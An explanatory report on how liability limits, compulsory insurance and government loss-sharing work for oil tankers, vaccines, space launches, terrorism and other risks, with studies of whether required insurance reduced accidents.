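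Governments began to write these rules after the tanker Torrey Canyon hit a reef off Cornwall in 1967. The rules now make a tanker's owner strictly liable for a spill up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, about $125 million for the largest. The owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to that limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The limit is lifted only if the owner caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. This is much harder to prove than a breach of a safety rule, which is enough to remove the American cap.

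If the damage exceeds the owner's limit, an international fund raises total compensation to about $280 million. Countries can also join a supplementary fund that raises it to about $1 billion. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea each year finance both funds.

Suppose a tanker with a liability limit of $100 million causes $500 million of damage. The insurer pays the first $100 million and the main fund pays the next $180 million. If the country has joined the supplementary fund, that fund pays the remaining $220 million. Otherwise, victims receive 56% of their losses.

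Most of the insurers are mutuals known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Twelve clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share the largest claims among themselves. The members of a club pay for each other's accidents, so the club has good reason to inspect ships and turn away bad ones. Oil importers have a weaker incentive to insist on safe ships, because an importer's contribution depends on how much oil it receives, and hiring a safer ship does not reduce it.

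The scheme has also run out of money. The tanker Prestige broke up off Spain in 2002, before the supplementary fund existed. The owner's insurance and the main fund together provided €171.5 million, and the fund at first paid only 15% of each claim. Spanish courts eventually put the damage at more than €1.4 billion. They also removed the owner's right to limit its liability, but the owner was a company set up to hold a single ship, which had sunk. The courts therefore ordered its insurer to pay up to $1 billion, and the insurer has fought the order in the English courts for years.

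The United States stayed outside these treaties and put its own tanker rules in the Oil Pollution Act. Tanker owners must prove they can pay up to a cap based on the ship's size. In 1994 the P&I clubs refused to provide the guarantees owners needed as proof, because they did not want American claimants to sue them directly. The industry warned that oil deliveries might stop, but new specialist insurers provided the guarantees and deliveries continued.

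One large company did react as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. Shell announced in 1990 that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports. Its oil could still arrive on ships belonging to independent owners, who had less to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins described the same move in hazardous industries, though here the insurance requirement guaranteed victims at least some money.

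Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes fell worldwide from an average of about 25 a year in the 1970s to 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an advisory body funded by shipowners. The steepest fall came before the American law existed, so the law cannot have caused it. Governments had already tightened tanker design rules in the 1970s, and navigation improved throughout the period.

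Double hulls are the main rival explanation for the later decline. The Oil Pollution Act required them on new tankers and phased out single-hulled ships between 1995 and 2015. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011, from American accident records, that a double hull reduced the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents. But a National Research Council committee concluded in 1998 that double hulls had played little part in the drop in American spills up to then, because few double-hulled ships were in service. It attributed part of the drop to shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them and to stricter inspections by ports and oil companies.

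Liability therefore probably made tankers somewhat safer in the early 1990s, but the committee could not separate its effect from that of the inspections. American figures may also exaggerate the worldwide benefit, because owners had a strong incentive to send their better ships to the United States and use the worse ones elsewhere.

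## Vaccines, space launches and terrorism: losses the government agreed to share

Japan's government worked out its share of the Fukushima losses after the meltdowns. The United States Congress has sometimes agreed in advance to share an industry's losses because it believed companies would otherwise stop supplying something the country needed. It did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, commercial space launches in 1988 and terrorism insurance in 2002.

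### A vaccine shortage

The people a vaccine injures are the ones who receive it, so they are closer to customers than to third parties. Third parties mostly benefit, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others, so the public has a reason to keep vaccines on sale even when manufacturers find them unprofitable.

In 1976, the federal government wanted to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, but insurers would not cover the manufacturers' liability, and the manufacturers would not sell the vaccine without protection. Congress passed a law that made the government the defendant in vaccine injury lawsuits instead. About 45 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. The government paid roughly $90 million on about 4,000 claims, many of them for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

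A larger dispute followed over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by a health policy research group, describes a wave of public concern that sensational television programmes helped to create. The Supreme Court later wrote that parents and others filed nine lawsuits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine and health officials asked doctors to postpone booster doses. By 1986 Lederle was charging more than $11 a dose, of which about $8 was for legal claims.

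Some of these lawsuits were probably over harm the vaccine had not caused. In 2006 researchers tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been attributed to whooping cough vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations linked to a severe genetic epilepsy. If courts make a firm pay for more harm than its product causes, the firm may stop selling a product that is worth having.

### A fund paid for by a tax on each dose

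The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends injured people to a federal fund first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that they must file a petition against the health secretary before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000. Special masters, officials who work much like judges, decide the petitions. Petitioners don't have to prove negligence. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner has to show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause.

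A petitioner who accepts an award gives up the right to sue. Petitioners can still sue if they reject the award or if they withdraw after waiting 240 days without a decision.

The fund's money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose, or more for a vaccine that protects against several diseases. Buyers therefore pay for the injuries through the price of vaccines, although the government is a large buyer of childhood vaccines. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. It earned $169 million in interest that fiscal year, more than the $131 million it collected in tax.

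HRSA, the federal agency that reviews the medical records, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the fund had received 30,096 petitions by August 2026. Of the 26,670 decided, almost exactly half were found eligible for compensation. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. HRSA says the fund compensates about one person per million doses, but its figures (11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses) give nearly two per million.

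The fund has paid out about $5.67 billion, with 89% going to petitioners and the rest to lawyers. Petitioners' share is higher than the 42% Shavell cites for ordinary American lawsuits, though the 89% excludes the cost of the government's own lawyers and medical reviewers. By fiscal 2025, petitioners' share had fallen to 69%. Awards are now smaller, partly because the table has included shoulder injuries from badly placed injections since 2017, but each case still needs a lawyer.

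The process was meant to be quick, but a decision takes two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025. The award for a death is still $250,000, the amount Congress set in 1986, when it was worth about three times as much.

### Who makes vaccines safer?

The Act bars damages for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. For more than two decades it was unclear whether a parent could still argue that a safer design would have avoided the injury. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act bars all such claims. Manufacturers can still be liable for a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning.

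Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling left nobody responsible for making manufacturers adopt better designs. The majority answered that Congress had left design to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, and to the other federal bodies that monitor them. The tax does not encourage better designs, because manufacturers of competing vaccines pay the same amount per dose even if one vaccine injures ten times as many people.

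Monitoring has led to a vaccine's withdrawal at least once. The FDA licensed the RotaShield vaccine in August 1998, and reports from doctors soon linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. Health officials suspended its use in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The Act requires doctors to report certain reactions. It also created a commission that advises the health secretary on, among other things, the need for vaccines with fewer serious reactions (HRSA, 2025).

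Improving a vaccine's design has taken much longer. Japan switched in 1981 to a whooping cough vaccine that causes fewer reactions, but the FDA did not license one for American infants until 1996. Lawsuits might have sped up the change, but they might also have driven out the last manufacturer. The older design also had an advantage, because it turned out to protect children for longer.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

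Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, said in 2025 that the programme had "devolved into a morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption". KFF says he gave no evidence for this. He has argued that the programme should cover more injuries, including autism, although no credible research links vaccines to autism and special masters rejected the link in an earlier group of cases.

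The secretary can change the injury table after expert review and a public comment period. Adding a common condition could quickly exhaust the fund. For example, the $4.66 billion it held in 2025 would pay for fewer than 5,000 awards of $1 million each.

Kennedy can also affect which vaccines the fund covers. The law requires the secretary to add vaccines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends for routine use in children (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Kennedy dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines in June 2025, and the agency later revised its childhood schedule. A federal court suspended the new schedule on March 16, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*.

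His department has also put more money into finding injuries. Its October plan includes a new government clinic and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026)). A bipartisan bill from two members of Congress would instead raise the tax and the damages limits and require at least ten special masters (Office of Congressman Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026)).

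### Near-total immunity in an emergency

Congress gave manufacturers much stronger protection in emergencies. Under the PREP Act of 2005, the health secretary can declare that a vaccine, drug or other product is needed in a public health emergency. Anyone who makes, distributes or administers it is then immune from lawsuits, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Injured people can apply to a separate fund, which relies on money from Congress rather than a dedicated tax.

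This law still covers COVID-19 vaccines. The table's figures for the emergency fund come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and run to June 1, 2026.

| | Routine vaccines | COVID-19 vaccines and treatments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,152 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Deadline for an injury claim | 3 years | 1 year |
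| Who decides | Special masters in a federal court | Health department staff |
| Claimant's legal fees | Usually paid by the fund | Not paid |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |

The emergency fund had paid only 60 of the COVID-19 claims. It refused 7,298, most of them without deciding whether the product had caused the injury, so the refusals don't show that most claims were weak. It refused 2,944 for missing medical records, 2,633 for missing the deadline, and only 1,457 because the claimant had not proved a covered injury. The payments are also small. Three-quarters of those the fund has made since 2010, across all emergency products, were under $10,000.

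The US health department planned to propose a table of presumed COVID-19 vaccine injuries in November 2026. The table could make some claims easier to prove (Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*). A lawyer quoted in the article worried that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could add injuries without sound evidence and argue that courts may not review the decision.

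The public had good reason to want pandemic vaccines quickly, and the events of 1976 suggest that manufacturers might have withheld them without protection from liability. That is a reason to shield manufacturers, but it does not explain why an injured person should have one year to claim instead of three, or no right of appeal. Poor compensation can also make people less willing to be vaccinated. When the government tried to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox in 2003, fewer than one in ten came forward, and many of those who refused cited the lack of compensation for injuries.

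### Space launches

A rocket that goes off course could hit a town and harm people who had no part in the launch. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed near its launch site and killed at least six people. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview by the Effective Altruism Forum writer SWK, describes how the law Congress passed in 1988 divides such losses into layers.

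The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each licensed launch. For harm to third parties, this is the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The launch company must insure for that amount, up to $500 million or the most it can buy at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. The government may pay claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1980s prices, or roughly $4 billion now. The company owes anything beyond that.

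Suppose the FAA requires $200 million of insurance and a crash causes $5 billion of harm. The insurer pays $200 million, the government up to $4 billion and the company the remaining $800 million, if it has the money. The government would pay only if Congress voted the funds after the accident. If Congress refused, the company would owe $4.8 billion.

If the FAA's calculation is right, the promise costs taxpayers almost nothing. A one-in-ten-million chance of paying $4 billion has an expected cost of $400 per launch. Taxpayers also gain from the insurance, which must cover the government as well as the company. Even without the promise, the United States would be liable under a 1972 treaty for damage that launches from its territory do on the ground in other countries.

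But the calculation may be wrong. The GAO reported in 2012 that the FAA was still valuing each potential casualty at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988. For an accident that injured or killed 50 people, that figure would imply $150 million of insurance. If courts awarded $10 million per casualty, the government would have to pay the other $350 million.

Safety depends mainly on licensing. The FAA limits the risk that each launch may pose to the public, and it can refuse a licence or order a company to stop flying after an accident. The company also remains liable for losses above the government's layer, so a rich company has another reason to be careful, one that the owner of an American reactor does not have.

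No claim has ever reached the government's layer. Debris from a SpaceX Starship fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands in January 2025, but the reported damage was minor. More than 1,000 licensed launches and re-entries have taken place without a very large claim, so such claims are uncommon. Statistically, though, that record only rules out rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, which is 30,000 times the rate the FAA uses to set the insurance. It also doesn't show whether Congress would pay promptly, or at all.

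### Terrorism insurance

Standard commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001 (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, then refused to cover terrorism, and most states allowed insurers to exclude it from their policies. Terrorism cover "all but disappeared" (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

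The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires commercial property and liability insurers to offer terrorism cover, but nobody has to buy it (InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026)). In exchange, the government shares the losses from an attack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism and it costs insurers more than $200 million in total.

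Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the Act covers. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in terrorism claims would pay a $200 million deductible and $160 million of the remaining $800 million, and the government would pay $640 million. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers have to pay any more, and Congress would decide what to do for the remaining victims.

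The government charges no premium for this, but it has to recover most of what it might spend. If an attack cost insurers $20 billion and the government paid $12 billion of that, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of its payment, or $16.8 billion, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. Businesses that had declined terrorism cover would pay the surcharge too. After a much larger attack, the Treasury could choose not to recover part of the money, and taxpayers would bear that part of the loss.

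The programme does little to make buildings safer. Insurers can still charge more for a vulnerable building, but free federal cover gives them less reason to. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in 2005 that this may not be so bad, since guards and barriers at one building can lead terrorists to attack another. Their argument applies to deliberate attackers, so it doesn't justify subsidising insurance against accidents.

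The government has never paid a claim under the Act. The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so the surcharge and the certification process are both untested. Certification could be especially difficult after a cyberattack. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, asks whether a programme designed for physical attacks could work for catastrophic cyberterrorism. A criminal group that shut down hospitals for ransom might do as much damage as terrorists without meeting the Act's definition of terrorism, which requires intent to coerce the public or influence the government.

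The programme has still produced useful estimates in the meantime, because the government requires insurers to calculate what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government repeat this exercise for severe AI risks.

The Act expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it until 2034 and to raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026)). The Senate unanimously passed a different version in September. The House then scheduled a terrorism insurance bill for December 8, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026).

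### Would the industries have stopped?

Supporters of all these laws argued that a useful industry would shrink or disappear without public help. The evidence for this is strongest for vaccines. Manufacturers refused to sell swine flu vaccine in 1976, and two of the three DTP manufacturers left the market before Congress acted. But liability was only part of the cause of the 1984 shortage, which began with production problems at Lederle. Liability protection also did not prevent later shortages. In 2001 and 2002, the United States ran short of vaccines against eight of the eleven diseases on the childhood schedule, mainly because of manufacturing problems and companies leaving an unprofitable business.

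The shortage also justifies less protection for manufacturers than the law now gives them. They kept selling childhood vaccines between 1988, when the compensation fund opened, and 2011, when the Supreme Court settled that parents could not sue over a vaccine's design. The fund and the limits on lawsuits that were already clear may have been enough to keep them in the market.

The supply of terrorism insurance certainly collapsed, but the harm to the wider economy is less certain. In 2002 a property industry group that was lobbying for the Act reported that owners had delayed or cancelled more than $15 billion of projects because they could not get cover. Commercial construction had already been falling because of a recession, and it fell again in 2003, the programme's first full year. Building did not collapse when Congress let the Act lapse for twelve days in January 2015, but people expected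 a quick renewal, so the lapse is weak evidence of what a permanent end would do.

For space launches, the claim was only a prediction. The first licensed commercial launches took place in 1989, after the law had passed, so no drop in supply could have been observed before it. Companies said they could not compete with Europe's Arianespace, which had similar protection from the French government. In 2012, the GAO could not determine how ending the American promise would affect the industry's competitiveness.

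Airlines needed help most urgently. Days after the September 2001 attacks, insurers gave notice that they would cancel airlines' liability cover for war and terrorism, then offered only $50 million for harm to third parties. Airlines could not keep flying on those terms, because lenders and aircraft lessors required far more. Governments began covering the risk within days. The private market gradually recovered, and when the American programme for airlines ended in 2014, carriers bought the cover from private insurers.

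## What compulsory insurance did to accident rates

American airlines went back to private insurers in 2014. Private insurers have a reason to want fewer accidents, because they pay the claims and can save money by making their clients more careful. But insurance also brings moral hazard, meaning that insured firms may take less care. A law that forces firms to insure could therefore make accidents either rarer or more common. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Economists have tried to measure the balance in several industries, with different results.

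### What an insurer can do

An insurer's basic tool for reducing accidents is a lower premium for careful firms, but it may not recover the cost of finding out which firms are careful. If it spends $50,000 inspecting a factory and offers a discount because the factory is safe, a rival can match the discount without paying for an inspection. American Nuclear Insurers avoids this problem because it has no competitors.

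Insurers can judge risk more cheaply from past claims, and many raise the premium after an accident. This works for firms that often have small accidents, but it works badly for rare disasters, because most of the dangerous firms will have clean records too. A plant with a 1% chance of an accident each year has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a plant five times as dangerous still has a 60% chance.

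Insurers also use deductibles, which leave the first part of a loss with the client. Suppose a firm has a 2% yearly chance of a $100 million accident. Halving that chance would be worth $1 million a year to society. At a fixed premium, it would be worth nothing to the firm with full insurance and $50,000 a year with a $5 million deductible. The deductible therefore encourages only cheap precautions, and the insurer can't raise it above what the firm could pay.

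A policy can require precautions, such as sprinklers or trained operators, and let the insurer refuse to pay if the client neglected them. But refusing to pay also hurts the victims, which defeats one purpose of making firms insure. British law therefore makes motor insurers pay injured third parties even if the driver broke certain conditions, such as keeping the car roadworthy. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver, though the driver may not have it.

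If the law requires insurance, an insurer can threaten to close a firm by refusing to cover it, but the threat fails if even one lax insurer will cover the firm. If every insurer becomes frightened at once and refuses cover, careful firms have to close along with the dangerous ones.

Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers fund crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In 1983 the insurer State Farm won a Supreme Court case against the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. When one insurer pays for research, its competitors benefit too, so insurers usually fund research through joint bodies. Their interest in safety is limited, because an industry with few accidents will eventually buy less insurance.

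### Required cover that firms could not buy

Excluding a risk from the policy is often cheaper for an insurer than reducing it. In the early 1970s, for example, American insurers began to exclude pollution from ordinary business liability policies unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Many courts still made them pay for leaks that had gone on for years, so in the mid-1980s insurers rewrote the standard policy to exclude nearly all pollution. The specialist market that might have replaced this cover was collapsing at about the same time.

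A large company without pollution cover may take more care because more of its own money is at stake, but a small one may be unable to pay its victims, which is why federal law required some firms to have cover. In November 1985 roughly two-thirds of the country's land disposal sites for hazardous waste lost their permission to operate because their owners had not certified that they met the rules on groundwater monitoring and financial cover. Some of these sites were dangerous and needed to close, but a site's lack of insurance is weak evidence that it is dangerous when insurers are refusing almost everyone.

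Petrol stations faced the same difficulty. Most of their underground tanks were bare steel, which rusts, and a leak can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, either from an insurer or from a state fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) describes the protests by station owners, who said that many of them would close because private cover was expensive and few insurers sold it.

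Many states responded by setting up their own funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, and a tax of about one cent a gallon on fuel paid for the rest. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one. The funds kept stations open, but they gave owners almost no reason to do more to prevent leaks than the federal technical standards required.

Even those standards were hard to enforce through the funds. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that states often paid for a clean-up even when the owner had broken the rules. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and refusing it would have delayed the clean-up.

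### Michigan's fuel tanks

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 every tank owner there had to have private insurance. Yin and colleagues used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the two states and in Indiana, which also kept its fund.

Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier. On the study's assumptions, replacing them early cost about $2,700, less than the savings. Many insurers also refused to insure tanks that did not meet the new federal standards, years before the standards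 became binding on old tanks in December 1998.

Leaks became rarer in all three states, but the fall was largest in Michigan. The rates below include stations that had closed.

| | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

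Stations closed at nearly the same pace in Michigan and Illinois, so a general decline in Michigan's petrol stations can't explain the difference. About half of it came from stations that operated throughout the period, which removed tanks while stations in Illinois kept about as many as before. The other half came from closures, because the stations that shut in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks. Many Illinois stations closed abruptly in 1999, after the federal deadline for old tanks. This didn't happen in Michigan, which suggests owners there had already replaced or removed their worst tanks.

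The size of the effect is less certain. Michigan began with more leaks and with about twice as many tanks over 20 years old at its long-running stations, so it had more room to improve as every state moved towards the 1998 deadline. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 0.94 lower, which implies about 2,000 leaks prevented instead of 3,200. Only one state changed its policy, and the study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records but not for other changes in Michigan at the same time.

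Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks, since reporting one could raise their premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because state inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, buyers tested sites before purchase, and the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day.

The study is good evidence that risk-based premiums prevent accidents. Its main limitation is that Michigan's owners had cover both before and after 1995, when the price of that cover began to depend on risk. The study therefore doesn't show whether owners with private insurance had fewer leaks than they would have had with no insurance at all.

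In theory, compulsory insurance could reduce accidents. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak don't deter small firms, which can declare bankruptcy, and that firms ignore safety rules if the regulator rarely checks. An insurer that charges in advance according to risk can avoid both problems.

### Small oil companies in Texas

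Texas comes closer to a comparison between cover and no cover. In June 2001 its legislature passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to guarantee some of its clean-up costs, usually by buying a bond. A partial requirement had existed since 1991. The new rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to study the rule's effects.

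The bond was $25,000 for a firm with up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 wells and $250,000 for more. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of a bond depended on the firm's finances and safety record. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a bond company that has to pay can demand the money back from the driller, so the driller's own assets are still at stake.

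These were small sums for a large company, but the smallest fifth of Texas operators each had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue. The online appendix to Boomhower's paper tracks firms that had been producing since before 1997. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth left the industry, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%.

Output at the smallest 80% of firms also fell by about 5% as they came under the rule, but did not clearly fall when firms renewed their licences in other years. Most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some stopped, mainly at high-cost wells that may have done more harm than good.

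Pollution also fell after the change. Departing firms abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% across the industry and by 33% among the smaller firms, while large firms' violations hardly changed. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The evidence on which firms left is stronger than the evidence on pollution, because departures peaked in the year the rule took effect, while the pollution figures mostly compare the years before and after the rule. A rise in oil prices, for example, could have given firms a reason to keep wells instead of abandoning them. Boomhower checked this against Louisiana, where prices also rose but the rule did not apply. Blowouts fell by 69% in the before-and-after comparison and by 51% relative to Louisiana. The share of departing firms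 that left abandoned wells fell by almost 5 percentage points, from about 8%, with or without the Louisiana comparison.

The rule does not seem to have made the later figures look better by driving the worst firms to abandon their wells during the changeover. Small firms that left that year abandoned about 0.09 wells per lease, the normal rate for small firms before the rule.

Timing is a greater problem for the results on violations and blowouts. Boomhower dates both improvements from June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm needed a bond until the following March. Firms may have improved their records early to get a cheaper bond, but some other change that summer could also explain the improvements. The state's other new oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely causes.

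The bonds did more to change who ran the wells than to pay for sealing them. A firm with 99 wells and a $50,000 bond had guaranteed about $505 per well, although sealing one can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. By April 2026 the state had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphaned wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of them the bonds would not cover the average cost of sealing an orphaned well.

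### Deaths at work

Workers' compensation is an older form of compulsory cover. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states passed laws that made employers pay for injuries at work even if they had not been negligent. Employers generally had to insure or show they could pay. These laws changed liability and insurance together, so their effects on safety can't be attributed to insurance alone.

Workers' compensation laws raised the cost of a workplace death. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that before the laws, a dead worker's family received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many families who received nothing. Under the new laws, payments in most states were worth between two and eight years' earnings. Employers with dangerous workplaces also paid somewhat higher premiums.

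The results of workers' compensation laws varied by industry. James Chelius used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that the laws reduced deaths from machinery accidents. David Buffum later reanalyzed the same data and, in some versions of the analysis, found a smaller reduction that could not be distinguished from chance. In coal mining, Fishback compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate. Buffum put the increase at 19%.

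Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents. A factory owner could put guards on blades and watch dozens of workers from a catwalk. Coal miners worked in separate rooms far underground and were paid by how much coal they dug, so a miner could earn more by loading his car before propping up the roof. Once his family could count on compensation, he had less reason to set the props first. The mine owner could have hired enough supervisors to check every room, but that would have cost more than paying compensation for the extra deaths.

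Better reporting of deaths might account for part of the increase. The miners' response is also less relevant to third parties, who often can't prevent an accident. The mine owners' response is more widely relevant, because a firm that must pay for every accident will still allow those that cost more to prevent than to compensate. The premium will not change the firm's decision unless prevention becomes cheaper.

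Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that the death rate would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. Nearly all American employees had some form of this cover by then, so they had to extrapolate from differences in benefit levels among workers. This makes the estimate less reliable than a comparison of workers with and without cover.

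Nonfatal injuries seem to follow a different pattern from deaths, with most modern studies that Fishback and Kantor review finding more of these injuries when benefits are more generous. Workers may take more risks when they expect a sprain rather than death, but more generous benefits also give them more reason to report an injury, or to invent one.

### Car insurance

Car insurance is the clearest case in which a duty to insure seems to have made accidents worse. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. It concludes that more insurance led to more deaths on the road.

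Drivers in dangerous places may be more likely to buy insurance, so a simple comparison of states would not have shown whether insurance itself affected accident rates. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used a statistical method that relies on changes in insurance caused by something other than the individual driver's choice, such as a change in the law. The method can still mislead if states passed these laws because their accident rates were already changing.

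They also found that "no-fault" laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, and lawsuits against the other driver are restricted. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the increase at about 10%. Either figure suggests that the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive more carefully, even though they already have their own lives to protect.

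The amount of cover may also matter. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found more deaths where states had raised the minimum amount of insurance. It attributes this to high minimums giving some drivers more cover than they would choose, and so less reason to drive carefully. The finding is an association, and states that raised their minimums may have differed in other ways.

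The contrast with fuel tanks fits Shavell's model of insurers who can or cannot observe care. A tank's age and material predict leaks well, and an insurer can learn both from a form. In the years these studies covered, a car insurer knew a driver's age, address and past accidents, but it couldn't tell when he was speeding. A driver who had driven carefully to protect his savings could take less care once insured, and his premium would rise only if he crashed or the police caught him.

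Compulsory car insurance also pays many victims who would otherwise get nothing, so the extra deaths don't make it a mistake, but they do count against it.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data breaches, deals with a much faster-changing risk. Most businesses are not required to buy it, so it can show whether insurers make their clients safer but not what a mandate would do. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurance has done little to reduce clients' exposure to attacks.

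Cyber insurers had poor data from the start. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did. The first policies therefore covered little besides data breaches. As insurers collected claims data, attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

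Insurers also struggled to tell a secure company from an insecure one. They usually assess security with a long questionnaire, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if some important accounts don't have it. Insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry instead, so a company that spends an extra $2 million on security may pay the same premium as a careless competitor of the same size.

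An insurer would learn more from a technical inspection than from a questionnaire. But clients and their brokers dislike intrusive checks, and an insurer that insists on them can lose business to one that doesn't. Competition has therefore helped to keep inspections superficial, although it should reward the insurer that judges risk best.

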